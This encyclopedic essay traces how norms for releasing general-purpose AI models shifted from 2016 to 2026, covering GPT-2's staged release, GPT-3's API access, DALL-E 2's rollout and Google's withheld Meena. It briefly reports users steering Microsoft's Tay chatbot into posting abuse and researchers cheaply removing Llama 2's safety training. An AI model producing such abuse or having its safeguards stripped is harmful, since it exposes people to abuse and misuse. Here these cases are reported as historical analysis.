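# How the Norms for Releasing General-Purpose AI Moved Between Caution and Speed, 2016 to 2026

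## Kinds of release and signs of a norm

General-purpose AI models can do many tasks they were not specifically built for. The same model may draft a letter, fix a computer program and answer a chemistry question. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, are the best-known kind. A developer that has trained such a model must decide who may use it, in what form and how soon. From 2016 to 2026, developers made that decision mostly without binding rules, under expectations they shared with researchers, customers and rival companies. These expectations favoured openness at first, then caution, then speed, and in 2026 some developers turned back toward caution.

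### What a developer can release

A model consists of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units in a network. During training, a program runs examples through the network, checks how far the output is from what it should be, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary hardware can run and alter the model without asking the developer.

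The public rarely uses a model on its own. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, distinguish the model from the system around it. The first version of ChatGPT, for example, combined a model, GPT-3.5, with a content filter. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can continue to change both the model and the system around it after release. Outsiders then use the model through a website or app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers.

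Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranged release options in six steps, using systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. She works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download.

| Step | What outsiders can do | Example, by its original release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know the model exists | Gopher, a language model from DeepMind |
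| Gradual or staged | Use the model, or larger versions of it, in steps, with time for study between them | GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI |
| Hosted access | Type requests into the developer's own app or website | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API access | Connect their own software to the model on the developer's servers | GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the weights, but without some other parts, such as the training data | OPT-175B, a language model from Meta |
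| Fully open | Take the weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research community |

Further down the table, outside researchers generally have more to examine and the developer has less control over what people do with the model. Solaiman warns that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies, while open release makes misuse harder to trace or stop.

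The sharpest loss of control comes between API access and download. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that after release a host can still monitor use, cap it, cut off a customer, update a safeguard or shut the model down. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Safeguards trained into the weights can also be removed. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model for under $200 of computing. An open-weight release, which makes the weights available for download, is therefore permanent. Weights can also get out before the developer intends. Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

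A model that anyone can download may still be too expensive for most people to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced precision, takes at least eight top-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000 without the servers. A free hosted chatbot needs only a browser, so a "closed" product may reach far more people than an open-weight model.

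In a restricted release, the developer gives a finished model only to selected organisations, for a time or indefinitely, as Anthropic did with Mythos in early 2026. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that the public cannot use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the developer may release such a model later or keep it in-house permanently.

### Openness, timing and testing

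Releases differ in how open they are, how soon they come after the developer finishes the model, and how well anyone has tested the model first. Arguments about release tend to reduce these differences to a choice between open and closed. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) separated what a developer releases from when and to whom. Solaiman's range mixes access with timing. She places GPT-2 on the staged step only because she classifies each system by its original release, although anyone can download GPT-2 today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves staging out of its own version of the range, which has seven levels of access.

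Equally open releases can differ widely in timing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five open-weight releases. OpenAI released GPT-2's largest weights 264 days after announcing the model, while the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after its announcement. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came with weights on the day they were announced. However, these intervals start at the announcement, and developers choose when to announce, so a same-day release may follow months of private study or none.

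Pre-release testing checks a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before others can use it. It includes red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The length of testing has varied among closed models. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside testers had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also closed.

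An open release can also follow serious study. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained it as a malicious user might and measured the result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory questions relevant to biological weapons. Open-weight models already available from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. This comparison matters to the release decision because a release adds less risk when equally capable models are already out and nobody can recall them.

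### Recognising an unwritten rule

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". By this definition, a release norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about when and how a developer should make a model available. Developers who depart from it are expected to justify doing so.

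Counting releases will not reveal a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does but would do whatever their neighbours did. It uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they ought to. If ten companies all released quickly because each needed the revenue, that would be a pattern. It would become a norm only if a company that waited were expected to justify the delay.

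Finnemore and Sikkink accept that evidence of norms is always indirect, but they think there is plenty of it, because norms prompt people to justify their actions. Their example is the United States explaining why it had to keep land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. In AI, the comparable evidence is what developers do by default, what they feel obliged to justify, and what criticism they face when they depart from the default. When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019, it cited "concerns about malicious applications", and prominent researchers attacked the decision, one of them suggesting that it was a bid for publicity. Both the explanation and the criticism are consistent with openness being the norm in the field at the time.

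Even then, practice fell short of the norm. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or laboratories always published systems that others could run, and that they often left out details needed for straightforward replication. People can hold a standard, and criticise others by it, without always meeting it themselves.

A fully accepted norm is harder to detect because it provokes no reaction. If nobody comments when a company releases a model within weeks, either fast release has become accepted or nobody has a view about timing. Comparing reactions over time helps distinguish these cases. If companies have to explain why they withhold models in one year and why they release them in another, the norm has probably changed.

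There may also be no single norm to find. Early debate used the term "publication norms", which *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, says concern "when, how, and where research is published". The term suited papers and code better than commercial products. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, called for new norms, but *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, judged that norms for responsible development and deployment were still not well established. Companies also differed. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* contrasted Meta's open-source culture with OpenAI's more closed approach.

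### Why delay is weak evidence of caution

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI twice postponed the open-weight model that became gpt-oss. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* reported that chief executive Sam Altman attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing". In July he said the team needed more time for safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The two delays looked the same from outside, because each time the planned date passed without a release.

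Companies have many reasons to delay or withhold a model. It may be too expensive to run or not good enough to sell. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* expected companies to keep back their largest models partly because releasing them would be uneconomical, and partly because competitors could train cheaper models on their outputs (distillation). Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and usage data whether or not it makes anyone safer. Companies may also want to protect their reputations. Meta took down the public demo of its science model Galactica within three days, after critics pointed to risks such as disinformation, and this gave rivals a reason to hold back their own chatbots, whatever they thought about the danger. When a company gives no reason, any of these explanations is possible.

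A company's stated reason is still useful, though more as evidence about the norm than about the motive. A company usually gives an explanation it expects people to accept. If it cites safety for a delay, the people it wants to convince probably consider safety a legitimate reason to delay.

### Five indicators

The most direct measure of speed is the time from finished model to release, but it is hard to obtain because developers rarely announce when training ends. Commey recommends recording four dates for every model, none of which is the date it was finished: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of weights, and the point at which a given group of users can actually run it. Many models are also now released in stages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes a sequence of internal use, trusted outside testers, trials in certain products or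 countries, and general availability, and found that seven developers disclose their stages. A 2026 revision of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* adds that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used inside the companies before their public release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers at least a yardstick for the length of pre-release testing. It treats 20 business days or more as appropriate for most outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they may miss a dangerous ability. During longer tests, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the testers saw. The testers' access also matters. Those who can only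 send questions and read answers will miss things that testers with access to the model's internal workings could find. A week of outside testing may also be in addition to months of testing by the company's own staff.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Solaiman noted that many releases came with this kind of documentation although nobody enforced the practice, so its absence is informative. Timing also matters, because a card published weeks after the model cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model at launch.

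Any count of withheld models will be too low, because a company can keep a model's existence secret. A count must also distinguish withheld models from those used internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses "unreleased models" for those that only, or almost only, the developer can access, and "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or the evaluation of other models. A model on public sale can do such work too, so heavy internal use doesn't prove that a company is withholding anything.

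Withdrawn releases are easier to spot, as with Galactica. But a developer can fully withdraw a model only if it never published the weights. If it regrets publishing them, it can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but other people's copies will still work. This indicator therefore misses nearly all cases in which developers regret releasing open-weight models.

### The periods from 2016 to 2026

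In 2019, OpenAI broke with the research community's norm of openness by releasing GPT-2 in stages. From 2020 to 2022, several large developers kept their strongest models, including chatbots, behind APIs or did not release them. A period of fast public release began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI called its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models early so that the developer and society can learn from real use.

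In 2023 and 2024 companies also promised in writing to test models before release. Many published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These policies center on if-then commitments: if a model reaches a specified capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it continues work or release. During 2025 some tests got shorter, and some system cards came late or not at all. Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause and restricted the release of Mythos, and later that year some developers delayed or cancelled models.

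## GPT-2 and staged release, 2016 to 2019

Before 2019, machine-learning researchers normally put their papers online, often with the code and sometimes with the trained model. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described norms that "strongly point towards openness" and reported that researchers who held something back were usually protecting a future result from rivals. According to the law professor Rebecca Crootof, early leaders of the field created the norm of openness so that others could check each advance and build on it (*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, 2019). Many laboratories fell short of this norm, but nobody had to explain a decision to publish.

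### What unsettled the default

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. The company already ran XiaoIce, a chatbot in China with some 40 million users. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes filters, user studies and stress tests before the launch. Within 24 hours a group of users had found a weakness that the tests had missed, and Tay was posting abuse. The BBC's *Tay* (2016) called it a "holocaust-denying racist". Microsoft took the bot offline and apologised.

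Microsoft concluded from Tay that "one needs to iterate with many people and often in public forums", though with great caution each time. It could have taken Tay as a reason to test longer in private, but it reasoned that no company can predict every way people will abuse a system. Microsoft was able to learn in public because Tay ran on its own servers and it could switch the bot off.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* dealt with research, which cannot be withdrawn once it is published. Its 26 authors, from universities, think tanks and other organisations including OpenAI, expected AI to make hacking, phishing and propaganda cheaper. If researchers shared every new capability by default, attackers would get it too. They asked whether the field should delay or withhold some findings, as computer-security researchers do to give others time to fix a flaw. They suggested studying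 three options: risk assessments before publication, sharing only with vetted organisations, and "central access", which resembles the API access that OpenAI chose for GPT-3 in 2020.

Brundage and colleagues put these forward as questions and stressed the benefits of openness. They foresaw that a company might cite the risk of misuse when it wanted to protect its business, so they asked anyone who withheld work to explain why publicly. They doubted that restricting access to code would stop a determined, well-funded attacker, who could steal it.

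OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, published a Charter in the same year. Its stated mission concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety precautions. If another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

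The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy work alone would not give it enough influence. This commitment applied immediately, while the promise to step aside would apply only near the end of a race. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no promise to step aside in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026.

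### Four releases in nine months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more, though getting a good sample often took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The model also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

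In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company listed what it feared people would do with the model:

- write misleading news articles
- impersonate others online
- mass-produce abusive or fake posts for social media
- mass-produce spam and phishing messages

OpenAI therefore published a paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It accepted that some other groups could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

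In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy publicly again in six months and did not describe a series of releases. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, a change of position that MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) noted at the time.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of the full model | Also released or shared |
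|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Paper and text-generation code |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter | Sample texts from all four sizes; larger versions for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | About half | Report on the release so far; a model-sharing contract for others to reuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | All | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's reasons changed as the staged release went on. In May it judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and thought that many others could already train something similar. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version led it to reconsider.

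### What OpenAI looked for, and what it found

OpenAI sorted possible attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill or money who acted from ideology or curiosity, like the users who provoked Tay. The middle tier was programmers able to build a product such as a spam tool. The highest tier was advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, some of them backed by governments.

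OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that they found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but that these people understood little about machine learning and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI believed that press coverage of its announcement had prompted much of this discussion. By November the staff had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but no code or instructions for either.

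This kind of monitoring works for the lower two tiers, but government agencies and organised criminals do not usually plan on public forums. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Four outside partners studied the larger versions, most under contracts that took a long time to negotiate. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. When a person picked the best stories, readers found the 355-million-parameter version's output credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. The researchers then replaced the person with an automatic filter, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Average credibility on a ten-point scale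 was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing. The altered models produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector caught only a small share of this text, but it almost never flagged human writing, so a few flagged posts from one account would be grounds for suspicion. When OpenAI released the full model, the University of Oregon was still developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was still studying whether detectors worked after someone retrained GPT-2 on specialised text.

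OpenAI's own detector identified the full model's output about 95% of the time. At that accuracy, a platform screening millions of posts would wrongly accuse many people. In August, OpenAI had said that practical use would require 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

Most of these findings were unwelcome, since people believed the text, extremists could adapt the model, and detectors were not good enough to use alone. OpenAI still released the full model in November, largely because of what was already available. Readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version published in August, so the last step seemed to add little risk. Other groups had also released larger language models since then. People had found useful applications for GPT-2, including code completion and grammar correction, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI said it had kept to its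 schedule partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

Judging each version by how much it adds to the last has a weakness, because every step can look small even if nobody would have approved the total change at once. The step from the 355-million-parameter version to the 774-million-parameter version raised credibility more than the final step did, and OpenAI took it in August while saying that the Cornell results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

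### Who followed OpenAI

Crootof called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur", meaning an actor that tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm, and by October 2019 she could cite several organizations that had followed its example. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news. They held back its large versions at first and gave some researchers early access. Hugging Face limited the release of a chatbot and explained how people could misuse it. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, because the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 were the same size.

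These groups borrowed different parts of OpenAI's approach. AI21 Labs based its limit on what others had already published, so the limit would rise with each new release. Salesforce published CTRL, a model that let users steer the style of a text, along with an analysis of the possible social effects. It first tried out a review process from the Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes technology companies. OpenAI had co-hosted a discussion of publication norms with the Partnership in March and begun a joint project with it in June. Salesforce accepted the duty to think about misuse before publishing, but did not conclude that it should withhold the model.

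Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who was then a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. After talking with OpenAI and others, he decided not to, in order to help establish a norm of responsible release. The public lost less from his decision than it first seemed, since he acknowledged in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that his version performed significantly worse than the original.

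Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their replication of GPT-2 in August 2019, partly to show that replicating it was feasible. A norm of withholding works only if nearly everyone who can build the model follows it, and here one small team was enough to defeat it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, concluded that the machine-learning community had not agreed on firm publishing norms in 2019.

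### The charges against OpenAI

CSET also described a split in the first reactions to the decision. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it, even though GPT-2 did not seem especially risky to them, but many machine-learning researchers disliked it.

Some thought OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, summarised academics' complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had seen results early under an embargo, while he knew of no researchers who had seen the large model. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, supported gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

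OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage told VentureBeat that the laboratory was not confident people would use the model more for good than for harm. Jack Clark, its policy director, said part of the purpose was to start a conversation about how to assess such risks. None of this disproves the charge of a publicity stunt, because a sincere warning would also have made headlines. But OpenAI had the attention by the end of February, and it still spent months negotiating with partners and published several rounds of findings, including some that made its own later releases harder to defend. The publicity did do harm if OpenAI was right that it had drawn the attention of would-be abusers.

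Others accused OpenAI of betraying open science. Some critics proposed renaming it "ClosedAI", and *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an open letter in the magazine The Gradient, declared the end of the laboratory's "love affair with open source". Anima Anandkumar, director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, argued that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from replicating the work. The Gradient also ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), which disputed the common assumption that access to AI is always good.

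Crootof answered that openness has several parts. A laboratory can explain what a system does and why it is withholding it without releasing the weights. Outsiders can then judge whether its reasons are credible and criticise it if they are not. She thought that OpenAI's partnerships also reduced the advantage that closed research gives to large institutions. They did not remove it, since only four organisations were admitted.

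Cohen had a more practical objection. He told MIT Technology Review that large models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output, so withholding them slowed work on defenses. The team behind Grover had made a similar case for releasing text generators. OpenAI's later experiments partly contradicted this argument. A detector built on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, did better than one built on a GPT-2 model of equal size. Researchers could train such a detector on the sample texts OpenAI had published in May, but they could not use those samples to study what happened when someone retrained the full model for a new purpose. That was one of the main dangers, so the objection was still partly valid.

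### Did the lack of misuse show that the caution was needless?

The lack of observed harm from GPT-2 before November 2019 does not show that OpenAI's worries were unfounded. OpenAI had not yet released the full model to the public, which may be one reason nobody misused it.

Events after the release are better evidence of how dangerous the model was. People could download the Brown students' version from August and the original from November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, described the eventual impact as "nothing" in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. So the model was probably much less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, at least when used by the amateurs and spammers OpenAI could watch. Outsiders can't be as confident about what governments did with it.

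Whether the decision was a mistake depends on what OpenAI knew in February. As Mowshowitz points out, nobody then understood what a model this capable would do once it was public, and the concerns look silly only in hindsight. Releasing too early was also harder to correct than releasing too late, because a published model cannot be taken back. The nine-month wait slowed some research, which Cohen and Anandkumar rightly counted as a loss, but the loss was temporary. Crootof accepts this reasoning but also sees that, because harms are never fully knowable in advance, a laboratory that always treated irreversibility as decisive would publish nothing.

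OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every stage, so it could withhold the next size but could not recall the sizes already released. Mowshowitz therefore overstates OpenAI's control when he says that it could test its fears while still able to turn the model off.

Staging also did not demonstrably prevent any harm. OpenAI did not stop any release because of its partners' findings, and it never had to decide whether to abandon the plan with half of the model already public. It therefore gained practice in releasing gradually but not in stopping. Mowshowitz argues that releasing in steps is worthwhile only if a company uses the steps to work out when to stop.

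### The argument over GPT-2 in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. The company now expected gradual progress, in which developers would learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and it therefore favoured iterative deployment.

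Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, objected strongly to the new account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had put the model out in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden leaps. He was more worried about how the history was being used than about the history itself, because he thought the new account put the burden of proof on anyone with a concern, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them".

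The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage, though they also give OpenAI's later account some support. In its February announcement, OpenAI wrote about spam, fake news and impersonation, and did not argue that GPT-2 was close to AGI or that AGI would come suddenly. But it did quote the Charter, and in August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build AGI would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research. GPT-2 was meant to supply one, although preparing for AGI in this way did not require believing that it would arrive suddenly.

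Brundage's description also fits May to November better than it fits February, when OpenAI withheld the model without announcing any later steps. In 2019 OpenAI studied the smaller versions and looked for signs of misuse before releasing the larger ones. Under iterative deployment, as OpenAI described it in 2025, the company still tested models before release but relied on public use for much of its evidence about safety. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, told Nolan that the approach works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would.

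Sam Altman gave a third version in April 2026, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He called the concern about GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" but agreed with Brundage that it was connected to iterative deployment, crediting it with leading OpenAI to that approach.

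## Controlled access and unreleased chatbots, 2020 to 2022

Seven months after OpenAI published the last and largest version of GPT-2, it began offering GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large. It never published GPT-3's weights, and it decided who could become a customer. Over the next two years, Google and Anthropic built chatbots that the public had little or no access to, while other groups put large models online for anyone to download.

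### GPT-3 behind an API

When OpenAI (2020) launched its API in June 2020, it admitted a limited group of customers and put other applicants on a waiting list. Customers could experiment freely, but they needed a second approval before launching an application. OpenAI asked how risky the application was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It worried most about products that let people generate large amounts of any text they liked. Customers could reduce that risk by having a person check the output, limiting its length or restricting the topics. OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for purposes such as spam, harassment or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

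OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model: the revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work; the model was so large that few organisations except big companies could run it themselves; and OpenAI could respond to misuse. GPT-3's size somewhat weakens the argument about misuse, because the amateurs OpenAI had watched during the GPT-2 release could not have run the weights anyway, though well-funded groups could have. Since the API served both safety and revenue, choosing it does not show how much income OpenAI would have given up for safety.

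Outside researchers had a harder time getting access to GPT-3 than to GPT-2. Tens of thousands applied to a programme for academics, and OpenAI started with very few of them. It also licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company, as VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported. Commercial use grew quickly, and by March 2021 more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

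In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for developers in the countries it served, crediting "progress with safeguards". These included a free content filter and new versions of the model that followed instructions better. Anyone in those countries could now experiment immediately, but OpenAI still reviewed applications before they launched and monitored their use. It prohibited political campaigning and malware. It also prohibited adult content, because its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material.

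OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had caught and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for disinformation, but it also found advertisements for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, but a trial without the tight cap showed that the limit had made little difference to rule-breaking. These findings support OpenAI's argument that a developer learns things from real use that it cannot work out beforehand, though they cover only the misuse OpenAI detected. The company also admitted that it had filtered toxic text from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first regarded the model as an internal research project.

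OpenAI also found that customers overwhelmingly preferred the versions it had developed for safety research and trained to follow their intentions. It concluded that safety and commercial value often went together, but accepted that more powerful models might need longer evaluation, which would delay profits. In a footnote, it added that it was not suggesting every developer should adopt its approach. This was a modest position for the company that had gone furthest in developing controlled access and had hoped in 2019 to set an example for the field.

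### DALL-E 2 opens in steps

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions. One of their main recommendations was to release it only to trusted users at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI agreed and initially barred commercial use. It had been less strict with GPT-3, which companies were using commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias.

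About 400 people had access at the start. Analytics India Magazine reported that 200 were OpenAI employees and 165 were "company friends", such as board members, some Microsoft staff, and employees' friends and families. Only ten were artists or other creative workers. OpenAI said that with so few users its staff could review the images and study possible misuse. But it could learn little from such a group about how hostile strangers would behave.

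| 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Use that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 400 trusted users | |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | 3 million images in total |
| July | A million people invited from the waiting list, with paid credits and commercial use | |
| September | Anyone who signed up | More than 1.5 million users, 2 million images a day |
| November | Developers too, through an API | More than 3 million users, 4 million images a day |

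*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) gave some early evidence on misuse. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. Confirmed violations were therefore less than one image in 6,000, not counting any that went unflagged. By July, according to *DALL·E now available in beta* (OpenAI, 2022), the company had started rejecting uploaded photos with realistic faces and requests for pictures of public figures. It had also changed how the system handled words such as "CEO" so that the people in the images were more varied.

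OpenAI ended DALL-E 2's waiting list on 28 September (SiliconANGLE, 2022). Access had gone from 400 people to everyone in less than six months, while GPT-3's waiting list had lasted 17 months. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits better filters and "an iterative deployment approach". Competition may also have contributed. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox in the spring that some colleagues were keen to release DALL-E 2 because "others were catching up". By September the public could also use Midjourney and download Stable Diffusion. OpenAI had warned in its document on DALL-E 2's risks that even a harmless preview might lead other developers to invest more in similar technology.

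### Three companies agree on principles

In June 2022 OpenAI published joint recommendations with AI21 Labs, which had limited its own text generator in 2019, and Cohere, another seller of language models. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) asks providers to do the following:

- prohibit harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and enforce the ban with tools such as filters, usage limits and approval of applications
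- evaluate models, reduce harmful behaviour and document known weaknesses
- seek advice from a wide range of people, publish lessons about safety, and treat the workers who review outputs with respect

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and two university research centres added supportive statements. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which wrote the principles, called them preliminary and expected to change them significantly. They set no minimum period of study, so a company could follow every recommendation and launch the next day. They also did not specify any test result that should stop a release or any penalty for ignoring the advice.

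The companies based the principles on their experience with APIs and hoped that open-source developers would find them useful too. Any developer could document a model's weaknesses, but usage limits and approval of applications work only if the model is hosted. Percy Liang, who directed the Stanford centre that supported the principles, praised them as a first step and called for more voices from universities, civil society and government. The principles show that the main API companies agreed on how to run a service, but the companies hadn't agreed on when a model was safe enough to offer.

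### Meena and LaMDA

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT's release. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube, started it as a side project. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) presented it in January 2020 under the name Meena. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 341 gigabytes of text from public social-media conversations.

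Google measured Meena's quality by asking crowd workers whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question mattered because a chatbot can answer "I don't know" to almost anything. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* reported 56% for the prize-winning chatbot Mitsuku. Neither measure covered truth or safety. Google withheld a demo, citing the challenges of safety and bias, but said it might share the model with researchers in the coming months.

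Inside Google, the Meena team asked for at least a limited release like GPT-2's. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that Google's leaders refused, saying Meena did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the AI principles the company had adopted in 2018. Some employees had also worried about such chatbots since Microsoft's trouble with Tay.

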